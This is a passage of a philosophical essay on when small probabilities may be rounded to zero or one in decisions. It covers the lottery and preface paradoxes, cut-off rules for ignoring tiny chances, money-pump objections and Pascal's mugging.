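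Suppose an agent faces 10,000 decisions, each with ε = 0.0001 and g = 1. In 9,999 of them L is 100, so rounding up does no harm. In the other, L is 1,000,000, and rounding up leads to an expected loss of 99. If each calculation takes time and effort worth 0.02, calculating every time takes 200, so she would do better to round up every time. If three of the decisions were dangerous, the expected loss from rounding up would be 297, and she would do better to calculate.

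Either way, she would do better still to round up by default and calculate only when the stakes look high. Even if she loses 0.001 each time she checks the stakes, her total loss is about 10. This is the argument for the default dispositions that Ross and Schroeder describe, and it depends on her noticing the dangerous decision.

She won't learn much from experience about how often that is. Someone halfway through the 10,000 decisions has an even chance of not having met the dangerous one yet. If she has met it and rounded up, the odds are 9,999 to 1 that nothing went wrong. Nearly everyone who follows the policy will therefore report that it has done them no harm, whether or not the policy is good.

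### How small doubts add up

An agent who treats many propositions as certain will probably be wrong about some of them. If she has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with probability 0.999, then on average one will be false, and the probability that all of them are true is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37.

This need not matter if each belief bears on a separate decision. With g = 1 and L = 100, each decision is worth 0.899 to her, and all 1,000 are worth 899, even though she will probably lose 100 at least once. But it matters a great deal if one plan depends on all the beliefs, as when an engineer runs a machine with 1,000 parts, any one of which can wreck it. For a single part, the break-even ratio of loss to gain is 999. For the whole machine it is 0.37 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.58, so he shouldn't run it even if a breakdown would lose him only as much as a successful run would earn. If he treats each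 part in turn as certain to work, he will run it anyway.

The figure of 0.37 assumes that the 1,000 propositions are independent. If they are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 0.999. It can also be as low as 0. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, but they cannot all lose.

Henry Kyburg posed the lottery paradox in 1961. It seems rational to believe anything that is probable enough, and 0.999 seems enough. It also seems that someone who believes several things should believe what follows from them together. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so she should believe that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help as long as it stays below 1, because a bigger lottery brings the paradox back.

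The lottery is less of a puzzle for action than for belief. Suppose a woman owns all 1,000 tickets and the prize is $1,000. Considering each ticket by itself, she treats it as certain to lose and sells it for a penny. She ends up with $10 instead of a guaranteed $1,000, so she has fallen for a money pump. But each sale fails the break-even test by itself. She gains a penny if the ticket loses, but the 0.001 chance of giving up $999.99 costs her about a dollar in expectation. If she had treated a ticket as certain to lose only when that was practically certain, she would have kept them all. More generally, if the values of her decisions add up, acts that each have a positive expected value can't together produce a sure loss.

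The philosopher David Makinson's preface paradox is harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of lotteries. An author has checked all 1,000 claims in her book and believes each one, but in the preface she apologises for the errors that no doubt remain. It seems reasonable for her to believe each claim and also to believe that the book contains an error, but these beliefs can't all be true. The book isn't guaranteed to contain an error in the way that a lottery is guaranteed to have a winner, and her evidence for each claim is the ordinary kind that people rely on every day. So she can't avoid the paradox by refusing to hold beliefs about lotteries. If she took all the claims for granted at once, she would see no reason to pay anyone to check the proofs.

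Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, offers a way to keep beliefs consistent without requiring credence 1. On this theory, the strongest proposition a person believes must be stable, which means that learning anything compatible with it would leave her credence in it above 1/2. She believes that proposition and everything it implies. Because the proposition is consistent, her beliefs can't contradict one another. When she divides the possibilities into a finite list, a proposition with probability below 1 is stable if the least likely possibility it includes is more likely than all the possibilities it excludes combined.

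"Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test in the fair lottery. The least likely possibility it includes, such as ticket 2 winning, has probability 0.001, the same as the one it excludes, ticket 1 winning. If she learned that every ticket except 1 and 2 had lost, her credence that ticket 1 would lose would drop to exactly 1/2. So she can't believe that any particular ticket will lose, and the paradox doesn't arise.

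But the result depends on how she divides the possibilities. If she distinguishes only between ticket 1 winning and some other ticket winning, "ticket 1 will lose" is stable. Uneven lotteries are awkward too. If four tickets have chances of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, "the first ticket will win" is stable, because 60% is more than the other three chances combined. She could then believe that the ticket with a 25% chance will lose, though in the fair lottery she couldn't believe that a ticket with a 0.1% chance will lose.

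The book's author fares worse. If she distinguishes every combination of true and false among her 1,000 independent claims, the only stable proposition with a probability below 1 is that the claims are not all false, so she can't believe any one of her claims. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. She can get her beliefs back by considering one claim at a time, as long as she doesn't then combine them. Similarly, the engineer can sensibly take a part for granted while he works on something else, but not while he decides whether to run the machine.

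But stability doesn't make a belief safe to act on, because the test doesn't depend on L. Someone who treated the 60% ticket as certain to win a $1,000 prize would pay up to $1,000 for it, though it is worth $600 on average. Leitgeb allows the threshold for belief to depend on the stakes, and anyone using his theory to decide when to round up would need to set the threshold that way.

Driving is an everyday example of a small risk that people take repeatedly. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein wrote *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* to explain why so few American motorists wore seat belts in the 1970s. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A driver who made 800 trips a year for fifty years would make 40,000 trips, which would give her about a 0.01 chance of a fatal accident and about a 0.33 chance of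 at least one disabling injury.

They tested both ways of presenting the risk on 79 people, most of them students. Of those who saw the figures for a single trip, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who saw the figures for 40,000 trips, 39% expected to wear one more often. But the first group also read that belts were unnecessary, and the second that they were important, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. Nobody checked whether the participants went on to wear their belts.

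Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists who considered one trip and officials who considered millions were each partly right. But if the danger of driving and the nuisance of fastening a belt both add up over trips, the two views should lead to the same answer. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying on a trip, a belt would halve it, and she would pay five cents to avoid the nuisance of fastening one. Ignoring injuries, she should wear a belt on a single trip if she values her life at more than $350,000. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, the danger and the nuisance are both about 40,000 times greater, so the figure is still about $350,000. Thinking about a lifetime of driving helps because people notice a 1 in 100 chance of dying but overlook a 1 in 3.5 million chance.

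The death rate has fallen since 1976, when it was 3.31 per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10. For trips of the same length, the lower rate would raise the $350,000 to roughly $1 million. That is probably too high for a driver without a belt, because the current rate includes the many people who wear one.

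In the motorists' defense, attention is limited. As Slovic and colleagues say, people who worried about every falling elevator and bursting dam would get nothing else done. Each safe trip also rewards a driver for not bothering with the belt, and about 99 drivers in 100 would never have a fatal accident. But a driver doesn't have to think about crashes before each of her 40,000 trips. She can work out once whether belts are worth the trouble, make a habit of wearing one, and then assume on each trip that she will arrive. The calculation takes almost no effort per trip, and the assumption does much less harm when she is wearing a belt.

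### When someone else chooses the bet

A driver's decision to ignore crashes doesn't make them more likely or more serious. But a policy's average loss is a good guide only while the decisions keep coming from the same source. An opponent who knows the policy can look for the decision in which it does worst and present that one to the person following it.

Wedgwood imagines a bet that pays $1 if Dublin is the capital of Ireland and has the bettor tortured to death if it is not. For most purposes he treats it as certain that Dublin is the capital, and this has presumably never harmed him. If he treated it as certain here, he would take the bet. As long as the probability ε that the belief is false is above 0, an opponent can make the expected loss as large as he likes by choosing a large enough loss L, limited only by how much the victim has to lose.

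Treating a near-certain belief as certain can cost people more money than they have with them, as an example from Greco shows. Huey, Dewey and Louie are playing a board game, and they tell Scrooge that a die can only land on one of its six faces. Scrooge offers each of them a nickel if it does. If it balances on an edge, they must hand over their piggybanks and half of everything they earn for the rest of their lives. Louie wants to play because he thinks the nickel is free, but Huey says the die might land on an edge, and Dewey agrees that they should refuse. If half of a lifetime's earnings comes to $1 million, playing is a mistake unless the chance of an edge is below about one in 20 million. In the board game, they can safely ignore that chance, because at worst they would have to roll again.

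Philosophers who assign probability 1 to whatever a person knows face the same difficulty. On their view, she seems bound to risk everything on anything she knows, which they call the prodigality problem. *Decisions and Higher‐Order Knowledge* (2017) tries to solve it by linking more important goods to higher-order knowledge, such as knowing that one knows. That gives her a reason to be more careful when more is at stake. But a bet with only a moderate loss can still be bad if the gain is tiny, so any such scheme must also account for the gain, g.

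The obvious reply to all these cases is that she should stop rounding up when someone offers her such a bet, which Greco and Wedgwood both think people do. She could still round up in other decisions, for example by turning down the bet on Dublin but booking a flight there to visit the Irish parliament. An opponent who makes her reconsider one decision therefore need not disrupt the rest.

The reply works well against the Dublin bet, where nobody could miss the stakes. It works less well if she responds to the wrong feature of an offer. Suppose she reconsiders only when she could lose more than $1,000. With ε = 0.0001, an opponent can offer her a penny against $1,000 on the same proposition, and repeat the offer 1,000 times. No single bet makes her reconsider, but together they put $1 million at risk for $10, with an expected loss of $90. If she compared the loss with the gain, she would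 notice that she is risking 100,000 times what she could win, a ratio that stays the same when a bet is divided into smaller ones.

Once she stops rounding up, she also needs a figure for ε, and she may have little idea whether it is one in 10,000 or one in a million. At 100,000 to 1, the bet is bad if ε is one in 10,000 and good if it is one in a million. But if g is $1, refusing a good bet costs her less than $1 on average, while accepting a bad one costs her an average of $9 if ε is one in 10,000, and more if ε is larger. Someone who makes it a rule to refuse long-odds bets from strangers therefore gives up very little and doesn't have to estimate ε.

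Another reason for her to refuse is that the offer may itself be evidence against p. Professional bettors pay attention to who is on the other side. *Bets* gives the example of someone pricing a security that pays out if there is life on Mars, who should ask a different price of a loudmouth in a bar than of a scientist. When the other person knows more than she does, she should go by what she thinks that person believes.

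Being offered a bet can itself be strong evidence against p. Suppose her odds in favour of p are 9,999 to 1, and a bet would win her g = 1 if p is true and lose her L = 1,000 if p is false. Her expected gain is 0.90. Now suppose the chance that someone would offer her this bet is 0.5 if p is false, because a swindler has found out, and 0.001 if p is true. The offer is 500 times likelier if p is false, so by Bayes' theorem her odds fall to about 20 to 1. The ratio of L to g at which she breaks even also falls, from 9,999 to about 20, and she would lose about 47 on average by taking the bet. At her old credence, the stakes were too low to worry her, so she has to take the offer into account before she decides whether she can still assume p.

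She can do that only if her credence was below 1 to begin with, so it matters that rounding up doesn't change the credence. But an offer need not be evidence of anything. Greco suggests that Scrooge may never have seen a die before and may simply like the payoffs. In that case the offer should not increase Huey's doubt, but he should still refuse, because the stakes alone are reason enough.

Refusing a bet is an easy defence because a bet does nothing to someone who turns it down, but ignoring a threat can bring harm. For the victim who was asked for $50, p is the proposition that the threat is empty, g is the $50 she keeps by ignoring it, and L is the harm, less the $50, that she suffers if it is real. If she stops rounding the probability of p up to one because L is large, the cautious act is to pay. The habit that protects her from Scrooge therefore gives the threatener what he wants.

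## Can a fixed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities work?

Someone who ignored every probability below a fixed number, whatever the stakes, could resist the man who demanded $50. His victim had a credence of 1 in 10,000 that he would carry out his threat. With a cut-off of 1 in 5,000, she would ignore him even if he threatened ten times the harm. But she would also bet everything she owns, to win a penny, on anything she was more than 99.98% sure of, so a different opponent could exploit her by offering such bets.

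Philosophers call this rule probability discounting. Most of them discussed it to explain why a sensible person won't pay a fortune for a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and had neither opponent in mind.

### Choosing the number

The problem goes back to the St. Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought that no person of good sense would pay even 20 coins to play. He suggested treating very small probabilities as if they were zero.

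*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) collects some of the cut-offs that later writers proposed. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which is a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a man's chance of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, because he thought that such a difference would worry nobody. In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot gave no figure but treated events of infinitely small probability as physically impossible. A century later Émile Borel proposed several cut-offs, from one in a million for human affairs down to 1 in 10^50 for the cosmos. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the rule in 2019, suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks that people may choose their own number within reason.

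Each cut-off puts a price on Bernoulli's game, because every toss that is likely enough to count adds about $1:

| Proposed by | Cut-off | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | about $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | about $17 |
| Borel (human affairs) | 1 in 1,000,000 | about $19 |
| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | about $50 |

Monton holds that people ought to ignore probabilities below their cut-off, while Nicholas Smith, who had defended the idea in 2014, holds only that they are permitted to. Smith also allows the cut-off to vary with the situation. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, the cut-off can be lower than every relevant probability, in which case nothing relevant is ignored. A threat usually has only a few possible outcomes, so Smith's version may not help a blackmail victim.

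Monton's main reason is that a person lives only once. Someone who maximises expected utility may choose an act that will very probably make her life go badly, and she can't count on later gambles to make up for it. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a choice between a sure $990 and a gamble that has a 0.001 chance of winning $1 million and otherwise loses $10. The gamble's expected value is one cent higher. Someone who could take it millions of times should do so, but someone who takes it only once will almost certainly lose $10. This is a fair reason for caution about long shots but a weak one for a cut-off, because 0.001 is ten times Buffon's number and anyone using his rule would have to count it.

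### What counts as one possibility?

It isn't obvious which probabilities a cut-off should apply to. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a lottery that draws a whole number from −1 up to some large limit and pays the player that many dollars. If the limit is 20,000, the lottery pays $9,999.50 on average, and the player can lose at most a dollar. But each of the 20,002 possible numbers has a probability of 1 in 20,002, so someone who used Buffon's cut-off would ignore every one of them and have nothing left to evaluate.

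The same trick works on a threat. Suppose the victim has credence 1 in 1,000 that a man will hurt her within the next 20 days, which is well above Buffon's cut-off. If she divides the possibility by day, the probability for each day is about 1 in 20,000. That is below the cut-off, so she can ignore the threat on every one of the 20 days.

Kosonen considers repairing the cut-off by counting two outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one to the other. If the victim doesn't care which day the man comes, the threat is again a single possibility with probability 1 in 1,000. But this doesn't help with Pruss's lottery, because a player prefers $501 to $500. The player could lower her cut-off until some outcomes counted again, but that would fail for a perfectly sharp dart thrown at a board on which every point pays a different amount, because the dart has probability 0 of hitting any given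 point.

The simplest version of the rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, has a second fault even when the outcomes are easy to tell apart. The agent supposes that some outcome above the cut-off will occur, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and then maximises expected utility. If she is offered a free ticket whose chance of winning $1 million is just below the cut-off, she doesn't care whether she takes it. Her indifference violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss violations of this kind in their criticism of the *de minimis* principle, the form that the cut-off takes in risk management.

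A tie-breaker deals with the free ticket. In what Kosonen calls lexical discounting, the agent goes back to ordinary expected utility whenever two options come out equal. But it fails in the following case, where the cut-off is 0.03 to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

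B is never worse than A, and it is better in the second column. In A, the $100 prize has a probability of 0.01. If the agent ignores it, she has a 0.50 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.99, worth about $5.05. In B, the same prize has a probability of 0.02. If she ignores it, she has a 0.49 chance of $10 out of the remaining 0.98, worth $5. So she picks A, and the tie-breaker does not apply because the two values differ.

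She could instead ignore unlikely states of the world, which are whole columns. Then she would drop the two middle columns for both options, find a tie, and correctly pick B. But what counts as one state depends on which options she is comparing. Kosonen's example uses a random number from 1 to 100 and a cut-off of 0.02. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2 and otherwise nothing. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on a 1 and otherwise $1.

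When she compares A with B, the payoff difference is the same for the numbers 1 and 2, so they form one state with probability 0.02. She counts it and prefers A, which is worth $20. When she compares B with C, only the number 1 has a different payoff difference from the rest. It has probability 0.01, so she ignores it and prefers B. When she compares A with C, the numbers 1 and 2 have different payoff differences, so she ignores each of them and prefers C. She now prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so a dealer could charge her a little for each swap until she is back with the option she started with. She can avoid this by comparing all three at once and picking B, but if the dealer then withdraws C, which she didn't want, she switches to A. If she instead compares each option with doing nothing, the failure in the table returns.

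The most promising versions take into account how good the outcomes are. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) describes one called tail discounting. When assessing an option, the agent ignores an outcome, except to break ties, if either the probability of doing at least that well or the probability of doing at least that badly is no greater than her cut-off. In Kosonen's stochastic discounting, she instead counts these extreme outcomes as equal in value to the nearest outcome that clears the cut-off. Pruss proposes something similar, with half of the cut-off applied at each end. In his lottery, she would lower the top prize from $20,000 to $19,999 and raise the −$1 to $0, which leaves the average unchanged.

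These versions handle the lottery, the free ticket and the table correctly. A victim also can't make a threat disappear by dividing it into days, because she adds up the probabilities of all the outcomes that are at least as bad. But this adding up also means that unrelated risks can force her to count a threat she would otherwise ignore. Suppose she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an equally great loss this year from a fire or an illness. Then the harm that the man threatens is no longer in the tail, and she has to count his threat even if its own probability is 1 in a million. Kosonen points out that looking only at gains and losses relative to a baseline avoids this. The victim would then ask how likely the man is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and could leave out the risk of fire or illness.

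### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that every way of avoiding long shots has a drawback. They imagine that God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives her 10 years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and she dies shortly afterwards.

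Each trade looked like a good one, but the whole series looks disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing such prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

- **Recklessness.** For any finite payoff x, however good, and any probability p above 0, however small, there is a finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for sure.
- **Timidity.** For any positive number s, however small, there is a finite payoff x and a probability p above 0 such that a chance p of x is no worse than a chance s percent smaller than p of any other finite payoff, however good.
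- **Non-transitivity.** There are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, it is always worth cutting a payoff's probability by the same small percentage, whatever the payoff and the probability, if the payoff grows enough in return. By making enough of these cuts, the devil can bring the probability below any number he likes. If betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless.

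A cut-off makes an agent timid, but only after she has accepted very long odds. If she values each extra year equally and uses Buffon's number, she accepts the first 9,205 trades, because each raises her expected years of life almost tenfold. She refuses the next because it would bring the probability just below 1 in 10,000. By then she has given up a certain year of life for about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night. With Monton's number, she would make 35,214 trades before stopping. So a cut-off doesn't do much to rule out the long shots that made people want one. Raising it would stop her sooner, but she would then ignore risks that nobody thinks she should.

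At the cut-off itself she faces the opposite problem. Suppose a machine will save 1,000 lives with probability 0.1, and an engineer can modify it to save 10,000. The modification has a 1% failure rate, which leaves a 0.099 chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.001 chance that the modification fails and the machine saves only 999. Beckstead and Thomas find the modified machine clearly better. They then repeat the modification, each time multiplying the main number by 10 and reducing the number saved in a failure by one. After 1,000 steps, the machine has a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1003 people and saves nobody if the modification fails. Anyone who thinks that a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 is at least as good as this has to reject one of the steps. A tail discounter whose cut-off was between 0.099 and 0.1 would reject the first, because she would ignore the 10,000 lives and count only the drop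 from 1,000 to 999. That cut-off is absurdly high, but the same problem arises at any other if the probabilities are scaled down to match.

The other ways of being timid have problems too. One is to suppose that there is an upper limit to how good things can get. If 10 billion happy years come close to that limit, then 10^80 happy years are hardly any better. A person with this view might prefer a coin toss that gives 10 billion happy years on heads and one hour of misery on tails to one that gives 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Tail discounting does better here, because neither side of a coin is unlikely enough to ignore. Its odd results come mainly near the cut-off, so how much they matter depends on how often a person faces probabilities close to it, and an opponent who knew her cut-off could arrange for her to face them often.

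### Paying for a ticket she already owns

Even tail and stochastic discounting violate independence, a principle of expected utility theory. It says that if A is better than B, then a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C should be better than one that gives B with probability p and otherwise C. A cut-off breaks this principle because the lottery multiplies the probabilities of A's outcomes by p, so an outcome that counted when A stood alone can drop below the cut-off.

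Kosonen turns this into a money pump. Suppose, for example, an agent values money in proportion to its amount and uses Buffon's cut-off of 0.0001.

1. She has a ticket that pays $1 million if a certain number comes up, which has a probability of 0.00015.
2. If the number comes up, a dealer will offer to exchange her $1 million for a coin toss that pays $10 million on heads and nothing on tails. She knows that she will accept, because the toss is worth $5 million to her.
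3. Before the draw, she works out what her ticket is worth. Since she will accept the toss, it gives her a chance of 0.00015 × 0.5 = 0.000075 of winning $10 million. This is below her cut-off, so she values the ticket at nothing.
4. The dealer now offers to cancel the coin toss for $10. Without the toss, she has a 0.00015 chance of $1 million, which is above her cut-off and worth $150. She pays.

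She now has the ticket she began with and $10 less, whatever number comes up. She could have kept the ticket and the $10 by turning the dealer down twice. Someone who maximised expected utility would have valued the ticket with the coin toss at $750, kept it, and paid nothing.

She can't escape by keeping the cut-off and considering only the offer in front of her, a policy known as myopic choice. She would refuse the dealer's offer before the draw, because it would leave her with the same ticket and $10 less. But the dealer can run the pump in reverse. He starts her with the 0.000075 chance of $10 million and offers her the 0.00015 chance of $1 million for $10. She accepts. If the number comes up, he offers her the coin toss instead of the $1 million, and she accepts that too. She has paid $10 to end up with her original chance of $10 million. Kosonen also rejects myopic choice for the more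 general reason that it is irrational to ignore what one is going to do next.

Another policy is resolute choice, in which the agent decides in advance to refuse the coin toss and then refuses it, even though by then she would rather accept. In this case she only has to keep a guaranteed million instead of gambling, which many people would do anyway. Kosonen's objection depends on a second case, in which the agent can lose.

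Suppose a different number has a probability of 0.0002. If it doesn't come up, the agent gets $1. If it does, she faces a 49% chance of losing $1 million and a 51% chance of getting $1, unless she accepts an offer to walk away with nothing. If she plans to refuse the offer, her chance before the draw of losing the million is 0.0002 × 0.49 = 0.000098. This is below her cut-off, so she ignores it and prefers the plan, which makes her slightly more likely to get the dollar. If she is resolute, she will stick to the plan when the number comes up, and accept a 49% chance of losing $1 million for a 51% chance of $1. She would do the same however large the loss was. Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends this choice, and that even an agent who wasn't resolute would lock herself into it before the draw if she could.

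This seems to be a good objection to the cut-off but not to resolute choice. The plan was already bad before the draw, since it cost her $98 on average for an expected gain of about a hundredth of a cent. Without a cut-off, she would never have adopted it. The difference matters for blackmail because a victim may also have to keep to a refusal that has become unattractive. But some arguments against resolute choice don't rely on cut-offs, including Gustafsson's (2022) in a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments*.

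Kosonen also considers self-regulation, a policy that Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with cyclic preferences. Adapted to lotteries, the policy is to avoid, if possible, any option that may lead the agent to follow a plan she would reject if she could choose among all the plans directly. In the first pump, her preferred plan is to keep the ticket and refuse the toss. But if she keeps the ticket, she will accept the toss, and if she pays the dealer, she ends up with the same ticket for more money. Both options lead to plans she would reject, so she can't use the policy to choose between them.

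A narrower rule, never to pay for a plan that she could have for less, does stop her from paying the $10. But the dealer can get round it by offering to replace her ticket with one that has a 0.000149 chance of $1 million and no coin toss. The rule doesn't apply because she isn't paying more for the same plan, so she pays $10 for a slightly worse ticket than the one she had.

A related money pump exploits the jump at the cut-off. Suppose the agent ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. A chance of exactly 1 in 10,000 of winning $10 million is then worth $1,000 to her, but a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing, so she would pay hundreds of dollars for a tiny increase in probability. Kosonen finds this less worrying, because the agent at least gets something for her money. The agent could also soften the jump by leaving the cut-off vague, or by treating probabilities just above it as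 smaller than they are.

This vulnerability may reveal a problem even in someone who doesn't expect to meet such a dealer. In a passage that Kosonen quotes about a similar argument, David Lewis says that a person who can be exploited in this way has two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction. He grants that there aren't many sneaky bookmakers and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business. Kosonen adds that people who maximise expected utility with no upper limit on utility are also open to pumps. Those pumps involve infinitely many possibilities, whereas the dealer above needs only two offers.

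### Risks that come more than once

In a 2016 reply to Smith, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected. Kosonen reports that Isaacs raised a problem about choices made over time. For example, if an agent with Buffon's cut-off can earn a dollar by taking a 1 in 20,000 risk of ruin, she ignores the risk and takes the dollar. If she does this 20,000 times, she earns at most $20,000 and has about a 63% chance of being ruined.

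Smith and Monton both answered that an agent should evaluate similar choices together. Pruss similarly suggests trimming the outcomes of whole policies rather than those of single decisions. An agent who considered all 20,000 offers at once would see a 63% risk, far above any reasonable cut-off. This works well when she knows roughly what choices she will face, as a driver does. But an opponent can keep the number of offers secret and vary them so that they don't look alike. Grouping similar choices also doesn't help against the pump with the coin toss, because the agent faces two quite different offers, once each.

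The risks can also be spread over many people. Rethink Priorities describes a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each fire a missile at moderate cost, and each missile has an independent 1 in a billion chance of diverting the asteroid. If everyone fired, they would have about a 63% chance of success. But if each of them ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires. They could avoid this by counting everyone's missiles together, but then whether one person should fire depends on what distant strangers can do, even if she can't influence them, which Kosonen regards as a serious drawback.

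Rethink Priorities uses the same asteroid example to raise a problem for tie-breakers. Suppose someone can have one of two free missile launchers, one with a 1 in a billion chance of success and the other with a 1 in 2 billion chance. She should obviously take the first, but to see this she has to compare two probabilities that are both below her cut-off. If the difference between them is a good enough reason to choose one launcher over the other, it is hard to see why the larger probability gives her no reason to choose that launcher over none.

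### Ignoring what the evidence can't settle

These objections are hardest to answer when the agent knows the chances, as with coins and lottery tickets. Rethink Priorities therefore distinguishes known chances from credences that reflect the agent's ignorance of how the world works. At a well-regulated casino, the chance that a roulette wheel lands on red is 18 in 38, or about 0.474. At an unfamiliar casino, a player might think it equally likely that the wheel is fair and that it always lands on black. Her credence in red is then half of 0.474, or about 0.237. This number reflects her uncertainty about the wheel and may not be the actual chance of red on any wheel in the casino.

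A very small credence may be more precise than the evidence supports. A person's evidence might show that a stranger is unlikely to carry out a fantastic promise, but not whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. Rethink Priorities argues that she then sometimes has good reason to round the probability down to zero, or is at least permitted to. This makes the cut-off less arbitrary, because it lies where her evidence can no longer distinguish between smaller probabilities. The principles of rational choice don't change at that point, although she can no longer apply them.

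This is no longer a fixed cut-off, and it gives different results for equal probabilities. She should count a 1 in 10 million chance of winning a fair lottery, because she knows the odds, but she might ignore a far larger credence in a stranger's threat. She may also escape Kosonen's pump, since the dealer's tickets had known odds. But if a dealer made some doubtful prize depend on a draw with known odds, she should ask whether her evidence about the prize is good enough, not whether the product of the two probabilities is very small. If she used the product, the dealer could pump her as before.

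Not knowing the probability is a weak reason to use zero. Suppose the victim asked for $50 can't tell whether the chance that the man would carry out his threat is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Her expected loss from refusing is $100 at the first figure, which favours paying, and 10 cents at the second, which favours refusing. Her evidence doesn't settle which figure is right, so it can't justify using zero.

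Another proposal gives probability 1 to whatever the agent knows, the view that faces the prodigality problem. If she knows that the man is bluffing, she can ignore him without a numerical cut-off. Kosonen, drawing on unpublished work with Tomi Francis, argues that this proposal is also vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose ticket A wins a fortune if its holder guesses all seven lottery numbers, and ticket B wins a modest prize if she guesses at least five. The agent knows that A won't win, but she doesn't know that B won't. She has B, and a dealer will offer her A in exchange if she gets five numbers right.

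If that happens, she will no longer know that A is going to lose. For all she knows, the other two numbers are right as well, so she will accept the offer. But now she knows that A is worthless and doesn't want it, so she pays the dealer not to make the offer. She has then paid to keep a ticket she already owned. Kosonen allows that the case could not arise if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it, because an agent who might lose her knowledge that A will lose would never have had it.

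A threatener can exploit the same gap. A victim who knows this morning that a man is bluffing may stop knowing it when he sends her a photograph of her front door. If her refusal depended on that knowledge, she will no longer refuse, even though he may still be bluffing. With a fixed cut-off he would need to do even less, since raising her credence that he will carry out the threat from just below the cut-off to just above it could be enough to make her pay.

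## Can an opponent win by arguing that a small probability is not zero?

A photograph of a victim's front door is new evidence, but some opponents offer none. They ask the victim only to admit that their claim isn't impossible, which anyone who keeps her credences below 1 has to do. Then they raise the stakes until the small probability she has admitted outweighs everything else.

### Pascal's mugging

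Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing that many threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

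Yudkowsky worries that the tiny credence any sensible person would give this story may not be tiny enough. One standard way to make Occam's razor precise gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Suppose the stranger's story takes 1,000 bits, giving it a starting probability of about 10^−301. Changing "a billion people" to "3^^^^3 people" might take another 50 bits, which would divide the probability by about 10^15 but multiply the number of victims by far more. Yudkowsky raised the problem because an AI that strictly followed this calculation would have no reason to dismiss the stranger as a person would.

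*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal in an alley and tries to persuade him to hand over his wallet, which contains 10 livres.

1. The mugger promises to bring back ten times the money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money instead. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to bring him 20,000 livres than 100.
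2. The mugger now says that he has magic powers and can provide any finite amount of happiness. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16).
3. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair price. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion.
4. The offer is worth 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days on average and costs one. Pascal hands over his wallet.

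Pascal defended himself well at first by lowering the probability as the promised sum grew. The mugger defeated this defence by making him name a single probability that would apply to every possible promise before hearing the sum. Here p is the proposition that the mugger won't deliver. As with the bet on Dublin, the opponent can leave ε unchanged and choose a large enough L.

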